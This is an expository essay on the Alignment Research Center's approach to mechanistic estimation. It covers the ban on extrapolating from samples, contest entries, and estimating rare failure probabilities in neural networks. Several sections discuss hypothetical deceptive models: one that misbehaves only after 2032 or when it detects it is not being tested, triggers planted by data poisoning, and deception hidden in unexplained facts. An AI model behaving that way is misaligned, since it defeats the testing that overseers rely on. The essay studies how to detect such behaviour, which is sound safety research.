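- **Half-spaces.** Given k random directions, what is the chance that a random point lies on the positive side of all of them? This is also the chance that all k neurons in a one-layer ReLU network are active on the same input. Presuming independence gives 1/2ᵏ. But if two of the directions are 60 degrees apart, the chance for that pair is 1/3, not 1/4.
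- **3-SAT.** A formula consists of many clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x₁ is true or x₅ is false or x₈ is true". What share of all true–false assignments satisfies every clause? One clause rules out 1/8 of the assignments, so presuming independence gives (7/8)ᵏ for k clauses.
- **Permanents.** The permanent of a matrix is like its determinant, but without the minus signs. It is a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column and multiplying them together.

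In Neyman's account, the half-space algorithm replaces the running product after each step with a "sketch", the best polynomial approximation of limited degree. The estimate is the exact average of the last polynomial. The maximum degree depends on the computing budget, as K does for networks.

The resulting estimators roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for random half-spaces and random 3-SAT. For permanents, the result depends on the entries. If every entry is randomly +1 or −1, the terms of the sum are uncorrelated and average 0, so one can add up as many terms as time allows and count the rest as 0, as in Winer's estimate for the Liouville function. If the entries are 0 or 1, the terms are correlated, and ARC's estimator still lags further behind sampling. The algorithms depend on the high degree of symmetry in all these problems, so the results are better evidence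 that the general approach is sound than that it will work on something as irregular as a trained network.

### Pieces that cannot conspire

In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Winer also associates mechanistic methods with breaking a model into simple, independent pieces that "can't conspire against you". Winer suspects this property is much weaker than the ban on extrapolation.

Individual neurons are simple, but a neuron's behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons and with its own behaviour on other inputs. In the network with two hidden neurons, a neuron-by-neuron analysis correctly gives each neuron a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The estimate of 0.329 is still wrong, and the whole error comes from how the two neurons vary together.

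Studying neurons in pairs doesn't solve this either. Suppose a model does something harmful whenever the product of three internal signals is 1. If the signals are related like X, Y and Z in the coin-flip example, the model does this every time. Each pair of signals still looks unrelated, so studying pairs would suggest that it happens only half the time.

Hermite polynomials are a better way to decompose a neuron. Under a Gaussian, the terms 0.5·z and 0.199·(z² − 1) are uncorrelated with each other and with the remainder, so the three variances add: 0.250 + 0.080 + 0.011 = 0.341. Dropping the remainder therefore loses only 0.011 of variance. The lack of correlation matters most when an estimator drops many terms. If a thousand dropped terms are each about 0.001 in size, their total is typically about 0.03 when they are uncorrelated, but about 1 when they all have the same sign.

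Winer notes that many of ARC's algorithms build their estimates from terms that are subjectively uncorrelated, like the values of the Liouville function. Treating the terms as uncorrelated is reasonable when the weights are random, because nothing has arranged the terms. But gradient descent arranges the weights of a trained network, so the terms could be correlated without anyone noticing, and the estimator would then need an explanation that includes the correlation.

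The Liouville function also shows why this property is weaker than the rule. The sampling estimate and the mechanistic estimate add up the same m values and differ only in the number they divide by. Both are therefore built from pieces that cannot be coordinated with each other, but the sampling estimate still breaks the rule.

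## Borderline methods, and data that may be sampled

Plain sampling clearly breaks the rule and covariance propagation clearly obeys it, but many practical methods mix features of both. Their names are a poor guide to whether they obey the rule. To decide, we can ask where the estimate's values for unchecked cases come from.

### Verdicts on hard cases

Exhaustive checking means running a network on every possible input, which a computer can do for a network with 20 input bits (1,048,576 inputs). The resulting average is exact, and it is mechanistic because no unchecked cases remain. The Alignment Research Center describes its estimates for random MLPs as made "without running the model even once", but the rule doesn't require this. Neyman also wants an estimator to reveal why the average is what it is, which exhaustive checking doesn't do. Neyman still recommends it for the circuit that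 depends on ten bits, where the average is an accident with no further explanation.

**Formal proof.** A proof that starts from the weights is mechanistic. If both inputs to the neuron with weights 3 and 4 lie between −1 and 1, its activation can't exceed 7. This bound covers every input in that range, without running the network. But proofs usually give bounds, which can be far from the average. If the two inputs are independent and uniform over that range, the average activation is only 1.19.

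A proof about sampling, such as Hoeffding's, doesn't make an estimate mechanistic, because we still have to use the sampled outputs as evidence about the unsampled ones when we apply it to a particular network.

**Importance sampling.** Suppose an analyst is studying the loss that jumps to 100,000 when a Gaussian weighted sum exceeds 4.265. She has worked out from the weights that the threshold is around 4, but not exactly where it is. If she draws the sums from a Gaussian centred on 4 instead of 0, and reweights them to compensate, about 40 per cent of them exceed the threshold. With a hundred draws, she can then estimate the one-in-100,000 chance of a jump with a typical error of 23 per cent. Plain sampling would need nearly two million draws to do as well.

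She used the weights well, but only to choose which sums to draw. Her estimate still assumes that those sums are representative of the ones she didn't draw, so it isn't mechanistic.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) states that quasi-Monte Carlo, which uses fixed, evenly spread points, is not mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues had hoped to replace the informal word "mechanistic" with a formal test, because AI systems are much better at working with formal properties. The test was whether an estimator outperforms random sampling, even slightly. But quasi-Monte Carlo often passes it, so passing doesn't show that a method is mechanistic. They still sometimes find the test helpful as a rough guide for AI systems.

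Evaluating a function at fixed inputs can give a mechanistic estimate if the function's structure shows that its values there determine the average. For a standard Gaussian input, the average of any polynomial up to degree three is the average of its values at −1 and +1. If a function's formula shows that it is such a polynomial, two runs give the exact answer, and we know why. For ReLU, the same two inputs give 0.5, while the true average is 0.399. Someone who averaged the two values without knowing anything about the function would be extrapolating in both cases, and would get the polynomial's average right only by luck.

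Averaging over pseudorandom points is still sampling, even though a computer's random-number generator produces the same sequence every time it starts from the same seed.

**A Gaussian fitted to sampled activations.** This isn't mechanistic, because the sample supplies the mean and covariance for all the activations outside it.

Some methods calculate an estimate and then correct it with a few samples. The standard example is a control variate. The calculation is mechanistic, but the corrected estimate isn't, because the correction extrapolates from the samples.

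| Method | Looks inside the network | Uses random draws | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive checking | No | No | Yes |
| Proof from the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random checks, with a default from structure for the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Importance sampling guided by the weights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed test points, with no structural reason | No | No | No |
| Gaussian fitted to sampled activations | Yes | Yes | No |
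| Calculated estimate with a sampled correction | Yes | Yes | No |

The table shows that looking inside the network is neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be mechanistic. The same is true of avoiding randomness. Winer's estimate for the Liouville function may use randomly chosen numbers and still follow the rule, whereas quasi-Monte Carlo can break it even when completely deterministic.

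Whether people can understand an estimate is also separate from whether it is mechanistic. Anyone can follow an average over a hundred runs. But Christiano hopes that a structured network with a trillion parameters will have an explanation of roughly a trillion parameters, which an estimator could use but nobody could read.

### Other meanings of "mechanistic"

In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four ways that researchers who study the internals of neural networks use the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers work that explains a network through its causal mechanisms. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals, such as its weights or activations. The two cultural senses refer to work from the community that calls its field "mechanistic interpretability" and to research on interpreting AI models in general.

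ARC's meaning is different from all of these. Suppose researchers switch off one neuron while a model reads 100 prompts, and the model fails on every prompt to complete a name it had completed correctly before. They have found a cause, so the work is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense. Under ARC's rule, they still can't conclude that the neuron has this effect on other prompts unless they can explain why it should. ARC's calculations fit the broad technical sense because they use the weights, but the analyst's importance sampling fits it too.

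In the philosophy of science, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen (2005) describe a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The heart's parts, for example, include chambers and valves. The chambers contract, the valves open and close, and the arrangement and timing of these operations keep blood flowing in one direction.

ARC also cares about organisation, because you can't tell much about what neurons do together from their individual properties. But biologists learn how hearts work by examining some hearts and generalising to the rest, which ARC's rule would forbid for networks. Unlike estimators, their explanations also don't have to produce a number.

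### The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on ARC's algorithms for random MLPs. An entry receives a network's weights and estimates the average activation of every neuron in the last hidden layer over Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd scores each entry by multiplying its mean squared error by a factor that rewards using less computation, and lower scores are better.

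The contest rules allow any method, including sampling, so a good score doesn't show that an entry is mechanistic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore awards separate prizes for the best algorithmic contribution. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling, fine-tuned constants or opaque code. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), the judges want to see that analysing how the network works led to a better score, and slightly refined sampling is not enough. ARC awards the prizes at its discretion, which is hard to avoid while "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The prize criteria are also looser than the rule against extrapolation, because ARC remains interested in clever sampling methods based on interesting observations about structure.

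#### Deep networks favoured test points

The networks in the first phase had 32 hidden layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used one fixed set of evenly spaced test points for every network and scored 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, 4.2 times better than the reference score of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling.

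*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the published entries, describes a proof by another participant, ely2sh, that in infinitely wide random networks, points spaced this way give the lowest expected error of any set built in a similar way. But the proof concerns typical random networks and doesn't use the weights of the network being tested. If someone trained that network, the points would stay the same, but the reason for trusting them might no longer hold.

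*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* presents one mechanistic entry and one hybrid. The mechanistic entry, based on cumulant propagation, scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about two and a half times worse than plain sampling. The hybrid, which combines calculation with fixed test points, scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than plain sampling. It breaks the rule because it uses the outputs at 66,048 points to represent all the others. Most of its accuracy also came from those points, as jamesrahenry reports that the calculated correction reduced the error by only about 18 per cent.

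Some participants saved computation by running a small trial sample and dropping neurons that never fired in it. This infers the unseen behaviour of part of the network from its seen behaviour, and ely2sh measured the effect on the error. Dropping neurons that stayed silent on 1,024 trial inputs changed the error by only 0.07 per cent, but requiring at least 16 firings doubled it, and requiring 64 raised it more than fiftyfold. Neurons that fire rarely can have a large effect on later layers. Ignoring a neuron that was silent in the trial is usually harmless in a random network, but in a trained network that neuron might detect a condition absent from the trial, such as the year being 2032.

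Nobody can judge whether the top entry, which scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, is mechanistic, because its author had not published the method when jamesrahenry finished the survey in August. The original version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, warns that the published entries are a heavily selected sample. One participant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, and almost none had a public description.

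#### Wide networks favoured calculation

For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to make cumulant propagation more competitive, and the change had that effect. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry that tracks cumulants and never runs the network. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ and ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. 504aldo estimates that pure sampling would score about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on these networks, roughly 200 times worse.

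The results changed because of the shape of the networks. jamesrahenry compared a simple calculation with plain sampling, using the same amount of compute for each, and found that they did about equally well at the size used in the first phase. At a width of 1,024, the calculation did better than sampling to a depth of about 48 layers or more. The contest therefore can't show whether mechanistic or sampling methods are better in general, and even for random networks the answer depends on width and depth.

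Hybrids also became less useful as the calculation improved. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that gives 75 per cent of the weight to covariance propagation and 25 per cent to an average of about 4,000 samples. The samples alone have 2.65 times the mean squared error of the calculation, but the two sets of errors are almost unrelated. If they were completely unrelated, the error of the mixture relative to the calculation would be

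0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 2.65 ≈ 0.73.

The measured figure was 0.75, a reduction of about 25 per cent. By the rule, this entry isn't mechanistic, because a quarter of its answer is a sampling estimate. It also scored 56 times worse than 504aldo's calculation. 504aldo considered adding a sampled correction to that calculation, but the samples would have needed at least 33 times less variance to be worth the computation, and the best available trick reduced the variance by a factor of 1.5.

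#### Constants fitted to other networks

504aldo's entry is a borderline case. To save computation, it assumes that part of the fourth cumulant is proportional to the covariance, with one constant for each layer. 504aldo fitted these constants to eight public networks and doesn't know why the relationship holds. The entry therefore extrapolates from those eight networks to the rest, though never from one input to another. Winer's rule applies to "any object", so on a strict reading this step isn't mechanistic until someone explains the relationship. Pepper's learned correction raises the same problem on a larger scale, because Pepper trained it on about half a million networks.

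The fitted relationship halved the error of 504aldo's entry. But an earlier version without the fit scored 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 50 times better than pure sampling, so most of the advantage comes from the calculation.

Testing an estimator on many networks doesn't break the rule. Wu and colleagues checked their algorithms against billions of samples. These checks affect how much people trust the estimates, but not how the algorithms produce them. A fitted constant is different because it is part of the calculation.

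### Why the world may be sampled

The contest's inputs come from a known Gaussian, so an estimator can calculate everything it needs to know about them. But Winer points out in a post for the Alignment Research Center that nobody can work out mechanistically how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so someone has to observe what they ask.

Winer allows learning about the data from samples because nothing has optimised the parameters of nature to look good to us, whereas gradient descent has optimised a model's parameters to do so. ARC is therefore willing to sample the data, as long as its understanding of the model is mechanistic.

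This is a practical argument about deception, and it doesn't solve Hume's problem of induction. A sample of people's questions could also fail to represent future questions, but that would happen by chance or because people's habits changed, not because training had favoured questions that pass an inspection.

The argument doesn't cover data that someone has chosen to mislead, because such data is no more trustworthy than the model. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data, perhaps to make it misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. If one text in a million contains the phrase, a random sample of 100,000 texts has a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

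The model can also influence the data. In a conversation, people respond to what the chatbot writes, so a sample of whole conversations is partly a sample of the model's behaviour. To follow Winer's distinction, an estimator would have to learn from observation how people respond to a message, and calculate which messages the model will write.

#### A Gaussian with an unknown mean

Winer gives an example of how to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Suppose we know that the input x is Gaussian and we know its variance, but not its mean. We have T samples of x and want the average of f(x). The usual method is to run the samples through f and average the outputs. Winer instead uses the samples only to estimate the mean of x, then calculates the average of f over the resulting Gaussian.

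The mean squared error shrinks as 1/T with both methods, but Winer's method has a smaller constant. Suppose f is ReLU and x has a true mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Averaging the outputs gives a mean squared error of 0.341/T. The estimated mean of x has an error variance of 1/T, and near zero a small change in the mean changes the average of ReLU by half as much, so the mean squared error of Winer's method is about 0.25/T, or 27 per cent less.

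The difference is much larger for rare events. Suppose f is 100,000 when x exceeds 4.265 and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 1. Averaging f over a hundred samples has a typical error of about 32. Estimating the mean of x from the same samples, then calculating the average of f from that estimate, has a typical error of about 0.5.

The calculation is this accurate only because we know the distribution is Gaussian. Suppose one input in 10,000 comes from a wider Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3. This raises the chance of exceeding 4.265 by nearly 80 per cent, yet there is a 99 per cent chance that none of the hundred samples comes from the wider Gaussian. The method is also very similar to fitting a Gaussian to sampled activations, which the rule forbids. The method is acceptable because x comes from the world and we knew the shape of its distribution beforehand.

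Real data doesn't come with such a guarantee. Winer thinks the Alignment Research Center (ARC) will probably need at least some prior over the parameters of the input distribution, and suggests one in which a generative model with unknown parameters produces the inputs. Winer says ARC has spent very little time on these problems, although they now look like well-defined technical questions.

### Which facts may remain unexplained?

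David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubted that anyone could separate the facts that need explaining from those that don't. A language model learns that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Nothing in the model explains why a politician has that name, so an estimator has to accept it as an empirical regularity, a fact about the world or the data that can only be learned by observation.

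But "the model behaves well when we ask it to" is also an observed regularity. Matolcsi asked why an estimator that may accept the first regularity as a brute fact may not accept this one too. Deception could be hidden in a fact that the estimator never tried to explain, and the estimate would then be no better than a behavioural test.

This worry was more serious because ARC planned at the time to search for explanations with a limited computing budget, using a loss function to decide which facts were most important to explain. Matolcsi thought this choice was extremely hard to get right and that nobody knew how to make it. With a limited budget, some facts must go unexplained, and one of them could be the reason a model behaves well only while people are watching.

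#### Christiano's reply

Christiano's 2026 reply relies on ARC's newer position that every fact about pure computation, even the value of a queen in chess, needs an explanation. An estimator may learn facts by observation only when the data comes from an unknown distribution. How a model responds to a given input is a fact about computation, so the estimator can't rely on observation to learn that the model behaves well.

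This leaves a loophole, which Christiano discusses. Someone could describe the data as "random inputs, minus any on which model M misbehaves". M's good behaviour would then count as a fact about the data. Christiano answers that the facts we learn about data should be as simple as possible. Stating this fact requires describing M, so it is about as complicated as M, and no ordinary statistical or machine-learning method would lead us to adopt it. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is much simpler and takes up only a tiny part of a model's parameters.

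Christiano therefore doesn't need a sharp line between facts that require an explanation and facts that don't. The aim is to find a large collection of simple facts about the data and then calculate the model's performance from those facts and the weights. Some facts will have no simpler explanation. For example, if the data consists of pairs (x, f(x)) for a randomly chosen function f, one can only learn the pairs.

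Hilton's model with the date check shows what this would achieve. "Every input comes from before 2032" is a simple fact about today's data. Together with the weights, it implies that the model will behave well on such data. But the explanation has to include the date check, so it reveals that the model's good behaviour depends on the year. People who had seen only the good outputs could not know this.

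#### What the reply leaves open

How simple a fact looks depends on what else the data contains. If a company trains a new model on records of earlier chatbots behaving well, "chatbots behave well" may be a simple regularity in the data, just like "Obama follows Barack". An estimator would need to avoid applying that regularity to the new model. Christiano's principle that computational facts need a computational explanation should rule this out, but only if the estimator keeps facts about the data separate from facts about the model.

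That separation is harder to maintain when the environment includes other AI systems. Christiano wants explanations to include facts about a model's tools, such as the fact that its calculator gives correct results. Testing the calculator is a reasonable way to learn this. But if the tool is another AI model, training has optimised it to look good too, so Winer's reason for trusting samples doesn't apply.

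Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that has to protect a vault and designs a second AI, or hires people, to help. We can't tell from the helpers' past good behaviour whether they are achieving the goal by legitimate means. Christiano agrees that this would remain uncertain, and doesn't promise that an aligned AI will build aligned successors. ARC would offer that AI the same alignment techniques it offers human researchers.

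Someone also has to decide which facts about the data to learn. Christiano proposes learning everything needed to predict the model's loss, arguing that the model can't have learned more than this from the data. But that argument doesn't cover everything the model will encounter. A rare feature of the inputs may have had almost no effect on the training loss and still cause a catastrophe after release.

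Replacing the real data with a generative model doesn't avoid the problem. All the inputs then come from a known program and a random seed, so in principle everything is computation. But developers have to train the generator on real data, and its weights contain the same facts about the world. An estimator that has to explain everything would therefore have to explain why the generator writes "Obama" after "Barack".

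Christiano expects that ARC could test its approach to real data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. ARC has not yet managed this for trained networks, so nobody has tested its plan to distinguish facts about the world from facts about the model.

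## Rare failures

Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and never sees it fail. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 3/10,000.

At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures.

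This bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's ±0.014 for the same number of runs, because it uses the fact that every run succeeded. But after m clean runs it is still about 3/m, so lowering it to 3 failures in a billion uses takes a billion clean runs. If even one failure would be a catastrophe, a developer might accept only a 1 per cent chance of any failure across a billion uses. The failure rate then has to be below 10⁻¹¹, and showing this takes about 300 billion clean runs, or 300 tests for every use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query models billions of times a day, so even rare worst-case behaviour will occur.

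Low probability estimation is ARC's name for estimating the chance of an event too rare to show up in any feasible number of runs. Matolcsi describes a tester who can do only 10,000 runs and can't tell a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from one in a trillion. The tester would see no failures 90 per cent of the time at the first rate and almost always at the second, so seeing none is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Guessing zero doesn't solve the problem. If the failure rate is one in a million, zero is accurate to five decimal places, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

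The ban on extrapolation discards good evidence about ordinary averages but little about very rare events. Suppose an analysis of the weights puts the failure rate at one in a million, and 10,000 runs then produce no failures. A mechanistic estimator keeps its estimate, and a statistician who started from the same figure would hardly change it, because a model with that failure rate passes 10,000 runs 99 per cent of the time. The rule does serious harm only if the analysis greatly overestimates the failure rate. If it had put the rate at 1 in 100, the 10,000 clean runs would be overwhelming evidence against it, and the estimator would have to ignore that evidence until someone found the mistake in the analysis.

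### When the inputs change

A failure can be rare in testing and common later. Suppose a model fails whenever its input contains a certain phrase, which appears in one test input in a billion. If someone publishes the phrase and it starts to appear in one input in a hundred, the failure rate rises ten-million-fold without any change to the model. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give this kind of shift as a main reason to care about events that never occur in training. (This is Gabriel Wu, who did the work while visiting ARC, not the Wu of Wu and colleagues.)

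Hilton's model that behaves well until 2032 is an extreme case, because its failure rate could go from almost zero to one overnight. It is especially hard to test if it can detect tests, and some language models have already written that they might be being tested.

Hilton suggests that the tester randomise the details of news articles. Only a few of the articles then have to be convincing, and the task becomes estimating the probability of the bad behaviour on the resulting distribution. Wu and Hilton suggest making the distribution wide enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive after release. They say the definition of catastrophe must then be very strict, or the model could meet it by accident.

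Suppose the model checks three details of a news article, such as the president's name, and misbehaves only if all three look right for 2032. The tester doesn't know the right details, so they pick each one at random from a separate list of 1,000 candidates. If each list contains one convincing entry, one article in a billion triggers the misbehaviour, and a sample of 10,000 random articles will almost certainly not include one that does.

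Hilton hopes that an estimator could find three neurons inside the model, one for each check, and work out that the model misbehaves if they all fire at once. If the estimator can tell from the weights that each neuron responds to only one blank, it can try all 1,000 entries for each blank. These 3,000 trials determine how the neurons respond to all billion articles, so the estimator doesn't have to extrapolate from tried cases to untried ones. Because the tester filled in the blanks independently, the estimator can then multiply the three probabilities of 1/1,000 to get exactly one in a billion.

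### Three conditions at one in a million

Neyman's catastrophe detector, from a post for the Alignment Research Center, has the same form. It has three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million draws in total, and multiplying them gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ that all three conditions hold at once.

Neyman, by contrast, samples the conditions, so only the multiplication satisfies the strict rule. Making the whole estimate mechanistic would require calculating the three probabilities from the weights, or checking every case as with the three lists.

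The multiplication is also very sensitive to any dependence between the conditions. If the three conditions always occur together, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Sampling all three on the same inputs would easily reveal this, since every input that met one condition would meet the others. A weaker link, such as a hidden trigger that sets off all three on one input in a billion, is more dangerous because a few million draws would probably miss it. Neyman specifies that the conditions are independent up to small random variation that the structure doesn't predict. Because the product is so small, that variation has to be extraordinarily small too.

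Networks that collect evidence are especially likely to break the independence assumption. Suppose a model runs ten checks on whether it is really 2032, and each passes on one test input in a thousand. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 10⁻³⁰ chance that all ten pass. But a convincing document passes every check, so if one input in a billion is convincing, the real probability is about 10⁻⁹. An estimator has to account for this shared cause, because otherwise each further check of this kind makes the estimate another thousand times too low.

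The shared cause may also lie outside the model. Matolcsi imagines an AI that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and a sample of 10,000 prompts in which each property appears twice. Presuming independence gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹², that a prompt has all three. If the properties always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. Analysing the model can't show how often the properties occur together, because that depends on what people write.

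According to Matolcsi, ARC thinks nobody can hope for better here. If the model's weights encode a link between unkindness and untruth, the explanation should include it. Otherwise, the estimator doesn't need information that the model lacks. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it gives up on a practical use of the method, predicting how often a deployed model will misbehave. A model probably contains no information about how often users will provoke it.

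### Experiments on small language models

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tested several methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens (words or pieces of words), with each token drawn independently. They used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model giving its highest score to a particular token, such as "tree".

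For each model and distribution, the test used 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. At a billion uses a day, such a token would appear between one and 10,000 times daily. The true probabilities came from running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The methods under test had a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs, which Hilton rounds to 100,000 in the talk. With this budget, plain sampling would almost always return an estimate of zero.

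Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring inputs that were more likely to cause the event. One raised the probability of each input token according to how much it tended to raise the target's score. The other took a random walk through the space of inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it could find combinations of tokens that only had an effect together. The first, simpler method did better on the smaller models, and the random walk on the larger ones.

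The main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, ran the model on ordinary random inputs, recorded the activations just before the output, and split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 runs would give about 4.3 billion artificial cases. A sorting trick can count the failures among these without going through every pair. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

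Both kinds of importance sampling beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat a simple Gaussian fit to the scores. The Gaussian fit was barely better than always giving the best constant answer, which Wu and Hilton treat as performing the same as plain sampling.

These results provide little evidence about the rule against extrapolation, because none of the methods follows it. Quadratic logit decomposition uses the presumption of independence, but it takes the two parts from a sample and treats them as representative. Hilton also concedes that the distinction between methods that use the model's internals and methods that don't is somewhat arbitrary, since the importance samplers use gradients, which depend on the weights.

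The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remained interested in activation methods because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly enough. A search can also find one kind of trigger and miss another. If each kind causes half of all failures, the estimate will be about half the true value, and drawing more samples around the known trigger won't reveal the mistake.

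Wu and Hilton give an example where a search is impractical but an estimate is easy. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody has a practical way to find an input that produces a given output. But if we treat the output as random, the probability of any particular output is 2⁻²⁵⁶.

### The ranking depends on the penalty

The 2024 ranking also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. If p is the true probability and q is the estimate, their loss is

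p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the loss punishes underestimates much more. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, and several of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other target tokens. (Scoring by squared error on a logarithmic scale gave qualitatively identical results.)

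Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison on the same benchmark, using a loss that stays finite at zero and has a tunable penalty for underestimates. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

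They also added a method that splits a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For instance, eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten give a total probability of 10⁻⁸. The method starts with many artificial sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and randomly varies them, and then repeats the selection with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each step.

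When the penalties for over- and underestimates were about equal, this method beat all the 2024 methods on the one- and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition beat it because quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate. So the 2024 finding that importance sampling beats activation methods doesn't hold under every reasonable scoring rule. A developer estimating the risk of a catastrophe might well prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

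The new method isn't mechanistic either, because it starts from a distribution fitted to sampled activations and gets its estimate from random simulation. Parulekar and Liu add that some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark is also uncertain for the rarest targets. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the probability that the benchmark treats as true has a typical error of 48 per cent.

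### Small probabilities in random networks

The best evidence that a mechanistic method can estimate small probabilities comes from random networks. Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 if a neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The neuron's average output is then the probability of crossing the threshold. They estimated this probability by cumulant propagation up to the third order, and compared the result with an estimate from 5,695 samples, which took a similar amount of computation.

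For probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N, or about 1 in 570,000, the algorithm's relative error was under 30 per cent. The Alignment Research Center says more cautiously that the algorithm "sometimes" achieves this. At the same probability, 5,695 random draws have a typical relative error of 1,000 per cent, and always guessing zero has an error of 100 per cent. Sampling would need about 6.3 million draws to reach 30 per cent, roughly 1,100 times as many.

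A small third cumulant can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. Suppose a neuron's input has to be 4.6 standard deviations above its mean to cross the threshold. If the input is exactly Gaussian, the probability of crossing is about 2.1 in a million. If the distribution is slightly lopsided, with a third cumulant of 0.1 after rescaling the variance to 1, the average hardly changes, but the first correction raises the estimate to 5.5 in a million.

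Wu and colleagues tested this with two hybrid methods. One used samples to estimate only the mean and variance of the neuron's input, and assumed the input was Gaussian. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples, and did better. Cumulant propagation did better still, so it must have calculated the third cumulant more accurately than sampling could.

But cumulant propagation outperformed all the other methods only until the probabilities fell to about 1 in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. At sufficiently small probabilities, no method was significantly better than guessing zero. One possible reason is that, far enough from the mean, the correction for lopsidedness is larger than the quantity it corrects, so the estimator needs further terms. If the third cumulant in the example is −0.1 instead of 0.1, the same formula gives a probability of −1.3 in a million,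 which is impossible.

A probability of 1 in 57 million is still far larger than the 10⁻¹⁸ in Neyman's example. These networks also have random weights, and finding the structure in a trained network is a separate problem.

### Training against the estimate

ARC wants to use such estimates in training as well as testing. It calls gradient descent on a mechanistic estimate of the loss "mechanistic training". The method's main appeal is that it could penalise dangers that don't appear in any batch of examples.

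Suppose a network has a loss of one billion whenever a certain weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 6, and the sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum exceeds 6 for about one input in a billion, so these inputs add about 1 to the average loss. Ordinary training with 10,000 batches of 100 examples has only a 0.1 per cent chance of including even one of them.

A mechanistic estimator that has found the threshold can calculate the danger's contribution as a smooth function of the weights. Reducing the weights so that the standard deviation falls by 10 per cent lowers the contribution from about 1 to 0.013. Gradient descent on the estimate therefore reduces the weights from the first step, even though nobody has seen the danger occur.

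Training a model against a mechanistic estimate differs from adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. Wu and Hilton point out that training against an importance-sampling estimate is much the same as adversarial training, because it also needs examples of the bad behaviour. A mechanistic estimate could work even when no one can find an example. If a model misbehaves only on inputs whose SHA-256 hash is all zeros, a search will fail, but the branch that causes the misbehaviour is still in the weights.

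The Alignment Research Center expects models trained this way to generalise very differently, perhaps using more of their capacity to avoid rare dangers and performing somewhat worse in ordinary cases. It also hopes that good mechanistic estimates for the most advanced models would reveal deceptive alignment during training, even if a model behaved well on every training input. In the only demonstration so far, a small random network learned to imitate another. This shows that training on a mechanistic estimate is possible, but the demonstration didn't include a rare danger, and it doesn't show that such training makes a model safer.

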